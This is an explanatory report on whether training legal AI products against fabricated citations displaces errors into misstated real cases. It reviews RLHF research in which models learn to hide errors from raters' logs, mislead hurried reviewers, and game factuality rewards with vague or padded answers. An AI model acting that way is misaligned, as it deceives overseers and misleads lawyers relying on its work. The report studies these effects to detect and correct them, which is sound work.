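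GPT-5-mini may have improved partly by taking fewer risks. It gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini and cited better-known papers, with a median of 1,036 citations, against 743 for the papers GPT-4o-mini cited. In the Princeton experiment, by contrast, newer models cited more cases, and more obscure ones, than GPT-3.5 did. The academic audit did not test whether papers supported claims, so a real paper cited for a claim it did not support would have counted as correct.

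## Check whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Counting a model's errors does not explain why it makes them. One possible cause is RLHF, which rewards persuasive wrong answers as well as correct ones if raters cannot tell them apart.

### How a rater's blind spot becomes a reward

Suppose raters compare two answers to the question about the landlord who accepted late rent for three months. One answer states that three months is enough to waive the right to evict and cites Harlow v. Brandt. The other explains that Harlow concerned six months and that no decision settles the question for three. A rater who reads Harlow will prefer the cautious answer, but a rater without access to the opinion may well prefer the confident one, because it answers the question and cites a real case.

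Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does with ratings like these. They start from a standard formula for how people choose between two options:

> chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(value of B − value of A))

If results A and B are worth the same, raters choose A half the time. If A is worth one unit more, they choose it 73% of the time. A reward model infers the values from these choices. Given enough comparisons by raters who see everything, it recovers the true differences in value. Lang and colleagues instead assume that the rater sees only part of what happened and guesses at the rest, so the reward model learns how good each result looks.

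Their main example is an AI assistant that has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install a second piece of software. The rater sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can let the log record the error or add a command that hides it, which leaves the log blank, just as if the assistant had never tried. Not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6.

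A rater who thinks there is a 50% chance that a blank log conceals a failure values it at 0.5 × −6 + 0.5 × 0 = −3. That is better than −5, so training favors hiding the error. In general, hiding pays whenever the rater's suspicion is below

> 5 ÷ (5 + extra harm from hiding)

which is 83% here. When Lang and colleagues simulated this training, the assistant's behavior switched at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

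Very suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working, so the assistant should leave it alone. A rater whose suspicion is 90% would value the resulting blank log at −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure. So the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the model gives up real value to make a better impression. They call the hidden error deceptive inflation, a term that does not require intent.

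They also proved that training on partial views can go wrong only in these two ways. The proof rests on a simple identity:

> how good behavior looks − how good it is = average overestimate − average underestimate

If training replaces the best behavior with one that looks better but is worse, the left side grows, so raters must overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a log that always records the same events the same way. It also covers direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

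The same arithmetic applies to a rater who cannot open Harlow. Suppose, with invented values, that a supported citation is worth 1, an admission that no decision settles the question is worth 0, and a bad citation is worth −4. A rater who thinks 30% of citations are bad values the confident answer at 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 and prefers the admission. If the rater thinks only 10% are bad, the confident answer is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to them, and they prefer it. The break-even point is 20% bad citations.

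An existence check could therefore change what training rewards. Suppose that seeing invented cases keeps raters' suspicion at 30%, and that it falls to 10% once a filter removes those cases. Training would begin to favor misusing a real case over admitting that none fits, even though the training method had not changed. Loss of warning would then affect the raters who shape the model as well as the lawyers who use it. Nobody appears to have tested for this effect.

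Raters could in principle give the right ratings without reading any opinions. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the model behaves would judge it correctly on average. But the rater would have to update that knowledge as training changed the model, and the researchers consider this scenario unrealistic.

They also tried accounting for the rater's beliefs when calculating the reward. In four simulated cases, this led to the best behavior three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case did not contain enough information to identify the right goal. The method also requires knowing what raters believe about things they cannot see. As an alternative, they mention combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything. For citations, that would mean paying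 some raters to read the cited opinions.

### Earlier evidence about agreement and evasion

Lang and colleagues simulated their rater, so their result matters in practice only if real raters have similar blind spots. Sharma and colleagues had already reported some evidence that they do in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In comparisons of the kind developers use for RLHF, raters tended to favor answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one.

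However, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that Sharma and colleagues told the model to deceive in the part of their study that tested people. The test showed that a model can fool people on request, but not that ordinary training makes it do so. Magesh and colleagues' results also suggest that agreement with users is a minor problem in legal research products.

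Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024). The older models often evaded difficult questions. The newer models, which were larger and tuned with human feedback, answered more questions correctly but also gave plausible wrong answers where the older models had evaded. People who checked the answers often overlooked these errors. An evasion is easy to notice, so replacing it with a plausible error resembles displacement. But because the newer models differed in both size and training, it is hard to attribute the change to human feedback alone.

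Some later models seem to avoid answering more readily, as GPT-5-mini did in Naser's audit of references. Progress therefore does not inevitably produce the tendency Zhou and colleagues described, but GPT-6 Luna's frequent wrong choices in *Commit or Abstain?* suggest that it has not disappeared.

### The experiment with timed reviewers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people when nobody intends this. They trained small models on two kinds of task, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

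The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two choices, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

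The QuALITY experiment had two training runs, each with a different reward model. The task-specific one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for APPS. In a pilot study, reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this score and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

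Thirty-five experienced readers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, reviewed the QuALITY answers. They had the passage but only three minutes, much less time than it takes to read 5,000 tokens. Ten students with Python experience reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. No reviewer knew whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

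| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that reviewers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, so better answers explain almost none of the rise in approval. On QuALITY with the task-specific reward, reviewers' judgments ended up less accurate than chance.

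Wen and colleagues give the increases in the last row as 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers on both tasks.

The researchers compared acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each run. A harder set of remaining questions therefore can't explain the change. On many of these questions, errors that reviewers would have caught were replaced by errors they accepted, which is displacement. However, the training was not meant to suppress any particular kind of error, so the experiment shows that displacement can happen, but not that an anti-fabrication measure causes it.

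Training could have made up for lower detection by reducing the number of wrong answers. At the acceptance rates in the table, it would have had to eliminate between 33% and 38% of them to keep the number of undetected errors from rising.

The reviewers did not become careless, so loss of warning does not explain the result. Reviewers judging QuALITY answers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Reviewers judging programs spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of reviewers made more mistakes on the trained models' answers, so a few gullible reviewers cannot explain the result either.

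### What changed in the answers

Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence. Reviewers often saw that the original model's inventions were nonsense or irrelevant to the answer. The trained model's inventions were more convincing. When asked about money and open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics about national economies, and a reviewer cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The original model also sometimes argued for one choice and then drifted into defending the other, which helped reviewers see that it was wrong. The trained model did this less often.

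Another example is closer to a misused precedent. The models had to decide whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story were robots or an alien race. Both the original and the trained model wrongly chose the alien race and supported it with selected passages from the story. A reviewer of the original model's answer noticed that the quoted passage did not rule out robots. A reviewer of the trained model's answer thought that it provided "the evidence needed." Only checking whether the quoted passages support the answer would expose this kind of error.

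On programming tasks, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as code that would crash on an unusual input. But its programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, which made them harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests, while the original model's typically failed the first one.

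In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The reviewer rejected the original model's program because its clear layout revealed a missing condition. The trained model's program was too complicated to follow, and it passed all three tests the reviewer wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of simulated approval and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than under approval training. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning in general. On QuALITY, part of the difference arose because the correctness reward ignored the quality of the argument. The arguments were often unconvincing and left reviewers unsure, which the researchers counted as not accepting the answer.

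They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. In earlier work, such a detector had identified bad programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and argue that its setup made misleading answers much more likely than ordinary RLHF would. They agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and think it already has in products trained on feedback from users rather than hired raters. But they object to treating this experiment as evidence of how often that happens.

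The paper's main finding is that the reward model was not given the story. It scored the model's argument using only the question, the two choices and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

An appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper omits the passage from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the answering model's inputs, although that model received part of it, so a reader could not have discovered the problem from the table.

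The answering model also saw too little of each story, because the code cut it to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that about 86% to 88% did not. Without that information, a model can only guess and then argue well for its guess. When they reran the training with the original code, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

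They then gave both models the full stories. Llama 2 cannot take in texts that long, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the answering model reasoned before choosing instead of choosing first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, by their account, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two choices.

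Some of that improvement may come from the newer model or the new prompts. To test this, Chandna and colleagues kept both but withheld the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain required access to the stories.

This result also weakens their claim that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in the original setup, where the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell. When they took the text away from the newer model, the pattern did not return, so missing text alone was not enough to produce it. Their definition of reward hacking also excludes cases where a model's score rises while its accuracy stays flat. People might still find the model's wrong answers more convincing in those cases, which is the outcome Wen and colleagues were worried about.

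Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups, QuALITY with the general reward model, and recruited no human reviewers. Each run took eight powerful processors about three days, and their academic budget was small. They showed that correctness can rise under RLHF when both models have the information they need, but they did not measure how convincing the remaining wrong answers were.

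A rough calculation combines the two studies. The model got 51 of every 100 questions wrong before the corrected training and 28 after. Suppose reviewers accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before and 70.2% after, as in the original experiment with this type of reward. They would then accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and 20 after. Undetected errors would still fall, even if the remaining ones became much more persuasive. The acceptance rates come from a different model with a different setup, so this shows only that the two findings are compatible.

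### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text. They also say that common training software shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may be unable to avoid this. They still describe the misleading behavior as unintended, because they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so.

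Limiting the reward model's information is a reasonable way to imitate hurried raters, but the experiment gave the model less to work with than the reviewers had in its own human test. The reviewers had the passage for three minutes and could search it for a quotation or a name, while the reward model could not look anything up. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study as a precedent. Its judges also lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues note that they had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

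How much the flaw matters for law depends on what a developer's raters can see. A rater without a legal database is in the same position as the reward model, because the opinion that would settle the question is missing. The shortened stories are a separate matter. A chatbot without a search tool resembles the answering model that saw only the opening of the story, whereas a RAG product usually gives the model the relevant text. Neither team tried every combination:

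| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model does not see the story |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model sees the full story | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% | Not tested |
| Answering model sees only the opening | Not tested | Accuracy stays near chance; in the original experiment, people accept more wrong answers |

The untested combination in the top row matters most for legal products that use retrieval and hurried raters. It is also the situation in Lang and colleagues' theory, where the model sees everything and the rater sees only part. The theory predicts trouble if the answer that looks best to the rater is not the best answer, but it cannot predict how often that happens. When the model has the source, answering correctly may also be the easiest way to be convincing.

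On many legal questions, the correct answer is also the convincing one, so approval rewards accuracy. The two are most likely to differ when no authority fits, as with the landlord's three months, because the correct answer is then disappointing. Models probably also invent cases most often on these questions. A developer who suppresses invented cases without checking how the model uses real ones would be applying this pressure where the risk of displacement is greatest.

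### From stories and programs to citations

None of these studies tested legal citations. Sharma et al., Zhou et al. and Wen et al. all had people judge answers. Lang et al. used a simulated rater, and Chandna et al. measured only true accuracy and a reward model's scores.

The programming experiment is probably the best guide to what an existence check would do as a training reward. Passing two easy tests is necessary but far from sufficient for a program to be correct, just as citing a real case is for a citation to be accurate. Training on the easy tests produced programs that passed similar tests written by reviewers but were still wrong. By analogy, training on an existence check would produce citations that pass a lawyer's lookup but may still misstate the case.

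The critique also weakens this result less. According to Chandna and colleagues, the experiment's code cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun the experiment. The analogy is limited because lawyers can read a cited opinion, while the reviewers had no complete set of tests to consult.

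The corrected QuALITY run initially appears to support filters. The answering model's prompts described a fact checker that would compare each quotation with the story, mark exact matches as verified and flag the rest. The reward model's prompt included an instruction not to trust unverified quotations. This setup is close to a citation filter, and accuracy rose by 23 points.

The gain does not show that such a check works. Chandna and colleagues list new prompts among their changes, but they do not report that any software made the comparison or how many quotations passed. They also introduced the prompts together with the full stories and a newer model. In the run that kept the prompts but withheld the stories, accuracy barely improved, so describing a check to the models was not enough. Even a working comparison would verify only the wording, so the Belphin answer could pass if its quotations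 were exact.

A developer can check for the blind spot before training a model by scoring pairs of answers that are identical except for the citation. One answer in each pair cites a decision that supports the sentence, and the other cites a real decision that does not. If the reward model scores the two about equally, training on its scores will not discourage misstatements. With 200 pairs, a reward model that cannot distinguish them should score the supported citation higher in 43% to 57% of pairs by chance.

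The developer can test whether access to the court opinions would help by giving raters the same pairs twice, first without the opinions and then with them. If raters choose correctly once they can read the opinions, the developer can improve the reward by paying for access and reading time. If they still cannot choose correctly, the developer needs raters with more legal training. Companies that build legal products on another developer's model usually cannot run this test on its reward model, but they can ask that developer whether its raters opened the sources that the answers cited.

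## Check whether training against false claims removes them or changes their form

Paying raters to open every source is expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with software that checks an answer's claims and lowers the answer's score when one is false, even if it is convincing. But a model can raise its score in several ways, and only some of them help a lawyer.

### What the model can write instead

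Suppose a lawyer asks how many months of late rent a landlord can accept before losing the right to evict for lateness. The correct answer, from Harlow v. Brandt, is six, but the model's guess at the number would be right only 30% of the time. Once training stops rewarding invented cases, the model can learn the holding, answer "I don't know," leave out the number, speak vaguely, or cite Harlow for whatever number seems likely.

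The table gives each answer's average score under three simple rewards. The first gives a point if the cited case exists, the second gives a point if the case supports the sentence, and the third adds half a point for "I don't know."

| Answer | Existence | Support | Support, with half credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number, citing the invented Harlow v. Denning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A guessed number, citing Harlow v. Brandt | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
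| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Harlow v. Brandt concerned late rent" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Accepting late rent can affect a landlord's rights," citing Harlow v. Brandt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Six months," citing Harlow v. Brandt, after learning the holding | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The existence column shows the incentive for displacement, since a guess that cites a real case earns full marks. Checking support lowers the guess's expected score to 0.3, but admitting ignorance scores zero, so the model should keep guessing and be wrong 70% of the time. Half credit for "I don't know" makes abstaining the better choice.

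A model can give the incomplete answer or the vague one without knowing the holding, and both get full marks in every column. "Six months" becomes the best answer only if the reward also gives credit for answering the question.

A reviewer who sees "I don't know" can look up the rule, but omissions are harder to notice. If Harlow had also required written notice, a reader who did not know the case could not tell that the answer had left out that requirement. The omission might not count as a misstatement, so the number of undetected errors could fall while the advice got worse.

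### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of the four at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models encourage guessing in this way. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that is only 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so it maximizes its score by never abstaining. If two models know the same facts and only one admits what it does not know, the one that guesses will score higher. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

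They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and penalizing wrong answers by t ÷ (1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If p is the model's chance of being right, then

> average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3. Giving half credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for errors sets a threshold of 50%, the same as a penalty of 1.

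The 4-point penalty invented earlier for a bad citation sets a threshold of 80%. But the rule works only if the grader can recognize a wrong answer. If the grader checks only whether the case exists, p becomes the chance that it exists. That chance is nearly 100% for a famous case, so citing it raises the model's expected score, however little the model knows about the holding.

Training cannot easily supply the missing knowledge either. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text will make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Court holdings in little-cited cases are probably similar. A search tool helps, but the model still has an incentive to guess whenever the search finds nothing decisive, as with the landlord who accepted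 late rent for three months.

This argument about incentives does not measure how much hallucination test scoring causes. Experiments that change the reward come closer to measuring it.

### A reward that accepts "I don't know"

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained small open models with an all-or-nothing reward. A second model compared each answer with web pages collected for the question. The answer scored 0 if anything in it contradicted those pages and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore scored as well as a correct answer, and a model in training could have earned full reward by never answering. A separate penalty for moving far from its original behavior kept it answering when it was confident.

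On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, training reduced the larger model's wrong answers from 71 to 27 per 100 questions. After training, it said "I don't know" to 55 of every 100 questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18. When the researchers required an answer to every question, it got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% after, so it had learned when to abstain without learning new facts.

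In biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model was mostly leaving out claims it would have got wrong.

Other versions of the training worked less well. When the researchers weakened the term that kept the model close to its original behavior, the model gave very short, uninformative answers. When they rewarded the percentage of claims that software could verify, false claims still fell substantially, but the model wrote vaguer, trivially true statements. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas the all-or-nothing reward left it at 53.9. Training on another model's rating of overall quality raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%, which fits the evidence that approval is a poor substitute for accuracy.

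The successful reward may still let some false claims through. It penalized contradictions, so a claim that the pages did not address could go unpenalized, and models missed errors of that kind more often in Demir and Canbaz's tests. But the final evaluation of long answers required evidence for each claim, and false claims still decreased by that stricter standard.

### True but beside the point

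Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta ran into a different problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). They used software that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on several versions of the reward and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column of the table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

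| What the reward counted | Unsupported claims per answer | Supported claims per answer | Judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.1 | 23.5 | |
| Share of claims supported | 10.1 | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of supported claims | 10.5 | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share of claims supported, and relevance | 10.8 | 29.0 | 54.4% |

All three rewards more than halved the unsupported claims without reducing the supported ones. But unless the reward also covered relevance, the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

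A legal version of that answer would be a page of landlord law that is correctly cited but never mentions waiver. It would score well if it were graded by counting bad citations.

### Support at the expense of coverage

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured how much of each question the answers covered. For every question, they had models draw up a checklist of points that a good answer should include. They then trained two small models with different rewards. These are the results for one of them, Qwen3-4B:

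| Reward | Answers with every claim supported | Coverage (1 = everything) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but made the answers cover less. The effect was larger in the other model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, where the share rose from 20.6% to 51.2% and coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163. In early runs, this model's answers got shorter so quickly that the team had to penalize very short ones.

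Part of the improvement in support comes from answers making fewer claims. Suppose each claim has a 91% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with 16 claims is then fully supported 22% of the time, and one with 11.7 claims 33% of the time. On this rough calculation, cutting claims could account for more than half of Qwen's gain even if the remaining claims were no more reliable. Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the share of fully supported answers.

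The mixed reward improved both support and coverage in both models, although it improved support less than rewarding support alone did. So the trade-off is partly due to what the reward leaves out. The mixed reward did not make up for missing knowledge, since Qwen's biographies written from memory were almost never fully supported after training with any of the rewards.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a reward that combines accuracy with coverage, but bases it on facts already in the original model's knowledge. This restriction makes sense because requiring other facts would push the model back toward guessing.

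### How much displacement could hide in these results

None of these experiments measured how many errors a reader would miss. But when false claims fall far enough, displacement cannot outweigh the improvement for most readers. In the biographies by Chen, Asai and colleagues, subtracting correct claims from the total leaves about 21 false claims per answer before training and 5 after. Even if the remaining 5 were all undetectable, a reader who originally missed more than 5, and so caught less than 76% of the false claims, would now miss fewer. For the Meta model trained on support and relevance, that threshold is 51%.

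The reviewer in the worked example caught 95% of fabrications, so this reasoning gives no assurance for careful lawyers and invented cases.

The calculation also depends on the software that counted the false claims. If training shifts errors toward kinds the software misses, the measured improvement will be too large. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this risk by using different models to check claims in training and in the final test, but they did not have people verify the results because of the cost. Cundy and Gleave found that training with lie detectors led to honesty under some conditions and evasion under others.

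### Rewards for supported citations

The experiments described so far rewarded true statements whether or not the answer cited anything. A few teams have made the reward depend on citations.

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train search agents on questions built from several linked facts. The agent gets credit for a fact only if its answer names the people or things involved, the web pages it cites support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer. A wrong final answer earns nothing, and supported facts determine up to 30% of the score for a right one. The software counts at most 20 cited links so that an agent can't collect credit by citing a huge number of pages.

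On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the larger of their two agents answered 24.8% of questions correctly when allowed long searches. The same model trained only on right answers scored 18.9%. Rewarding support therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, at least on questions with short, checkable answers.

Those scores do not measure what share of citations supported their sentences. The reward can also miss misplaced citations, because it pools the text of all the cited pages before checking a fact. A legal product trained this way could cite Harlow for a rule that comes from another case in the same answer and still get full credit. Checking separately whether each sentence's citation supports it would prevent this.

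*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem, in which agents rewarded for correct formatting and right answers can learn to run searches and then ignore the results. The paper's own reward first checks that the agent says whether each search result helped and cites it by an identifier that appears in the results.

An agent could pass that check by citing any result, so a second test examines whether it relies on the source. The software replaces the cited source's text with unrelated text and measures whether the agent becomes less confident that the source helped. A judge model also scores how well the cited evidence supports the final answer.

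On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, the agent scored 78.0, while an agent with the same search tools but without the new reward scored 67.4. The researchers also tried removing the support score and the reliance test separately. Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed. A run with only the existence check would come much closer to showing whether such a check causes displacement.

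*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses a simpler reward, which gives a small model credit for finding the paper that a published author cited for a passage. Court opinions could provide similar training data, since judges cite cases for specific propositions. But the model would get no credit for finding an equally good case, and it would be rewarded for repeating any citation errors in the original opinions.

Developers can also let a model check its own links after training. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave three commercial models a tool that tests whether a web address works but does not check the page's content. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 links per question with the tool, compared with 46.4 in the main test, though other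 differences between the setups may explain part of that drop.

### Whether ordinary training increases fabrication

Post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, usually has many goals besides factual accuracy. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested how these stages affect fabricated citations by putting 900 questions about U.S. federal case law, science and medicine to open models saved at successive stages of training.

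On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Most of the rise came in the first stage, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and the last stage added nothing measurable. Asking for citations raised the rate in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%.

These figures come from an automated checker that makes mistakes. In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, it found 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were fabricated.

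Much of the increase comes from the models citing more often. Before post-training they gave between 0.1 and 0.3 citations per answer, and afterwards about 1.4. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, removed this difference by asking every model for a fixed number of computer science references. When asked for 15 references per request, the original version of one Qwen model got 2.3% entirely correct and its instruction-tuned version got 3.1%. The two studies used different models and subjects, but together they suggest that post-training mainly makes models cite more, without making each citation much less reliable.

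A crude reward could encourage this. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features, such as the number of citations in an answer and whether they were well formatted. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher in 86% of pairs, but this advantage almost vanished when both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that rewards cause fabrication, since the study never changed the reward during training. Following instructions to cite sources could produce the same pattern.

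### One rate for different errors

Naboulsi's study came closest to counting fabricated sources and unsupported claims separately. Naboulsi planned a separate category for real works cited for claims they do not support, but it came out empty. Courts and other researchers often find such errors, so the checking almost certainly missed them. Naboulsi notes that, for legal citations, the checker tended to confirm only that a case of that name existed.

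No published experiment appears to have trained a model against fabrication and counted both types of error before and after. The factuality studies count all false claims together, and the citation studies mostly report whether the final answer was right.

Developers' own figures can have the same limitation. Chen, Asai and colleagues took their definition of the hallucination rate from OpenAI, and report it as the share of claims in a long answer that are false or the share of short questions answered wrongly. Such a rate counts an invented case and a misstated holding equally.

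The overall error rate can fall even when reviewers miss more errors. In the earlier example of a filter that rewrites claims until the citation exists, the rate drops from 10% to 7.1%, so a developer could accurately report 29% fewer hallucinations even though the reviewer misses more errors than before.

To rule out that training only changed the form of false claims, a buyer needs the developer's counts of how many cited sources do not exist and how many exist but do not support the text, for the old and new models on the same questions. The developer should also report how often each model declined to answer and how many claims it made per answer. Otherwise a model that makes fewer errors only because it says less will look more accurate than it is.

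## Run a before-and-after test and correct errors without hiding them

A publisher that can switch off its citation filter, or a developer that has kept its previous model, can count both types of error before and after a change. Most of the work is having experts check every cited claim against its source and having ordinary reviewers read the same drafts at their usual speed.

### The same questions, with and without the change

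The questions should come from real work, such as a random sample of what lawyers have asked the product, with client details removed. Testers should finalize the list before they see any answers. The list has to include questions that no legal authority settles, like the one about three months of late rent, because displacement is most likely there. A test built on bar exam questions with well-known answers would miss much of the effect.

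Nothing else should differ between the two versions. If the publisher turns on a filter and adds a million opinions to its database in the same week, the test cannot separate their effects.

If a filter works on finished drafts, testers can save each draft before and after filtering to see what replaced each fabricated citation. If a draft cited the nonexistent Harlow v. Denning for a three-month rule, the filtered draft might give the correct six-month rule from Harlow v. Brandt, drop the point, or cite Harlow v. Brandt for the three-month rule. Only the third outcome, which misuses a real case, is displacement. Testers should also record sentences that lose their citation but stay in the draft.

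A change in training is harder to test because the old and new models write different drafts. Testers can list the legal points that each question raises and compare what the models write on each point. They should also have the old model answer every question twice to allow for chance, since a model that invents a case in one answer may not do so when asked again. The hypothetical figures below cover 100 points on which the old model's first answer cited a nonexistent case.

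| | Fabricated | Misstated | Sound, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, first answer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Old model, second answer | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| New model | 2 | 35 | 63 |

The new model misstates a source on 35 points where the first answers contained fabrications. The old model also misstates a source on 15 of those points when it tries again, so the training accounts for only 20 of the changes. This is still a bad result because, for the reviewer in the worked example, who catches 95% of fabrications and 30% of misstatements, undetected errors on these points rise from about 13 to 25.

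### Labels from people who have read the sources

The experts need access to every cited source and should not know which version wrote a draft. They label each cited claim as sound or as one of the five error types, and note which legal points the draft leaves out. Two experts should independently label some of the same drafts to show how often they disagree.

Courts have begun to publish similar categories. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* covers nonexistent citations, invented quotations, legal propositions not reasonably related to the source, and facts with no basis in the case record. The last category would need its own label if the drafts cite evidence.

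Borderline errors also need a label, such as "arguable," so that testers can report results with and without them. When the Sixth Circuit identified misstatements in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, it left out typos, sloppy citations and anything only arguably false, and said that including them would have produced far more. That exclusion makes sense for a court deciding whether to punish lawyers, but in a test it could hide displacement, because a subtle misreading of a real case is often only arguably false.

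### Reviewers under normal time limits

The reviewers should have their usual databases and deadlines. Each should see drafts from only one version, because a reviewer who has just found invented cases in the unfiltered drafts may read the filtered ones more suspiciously than a real customer would.

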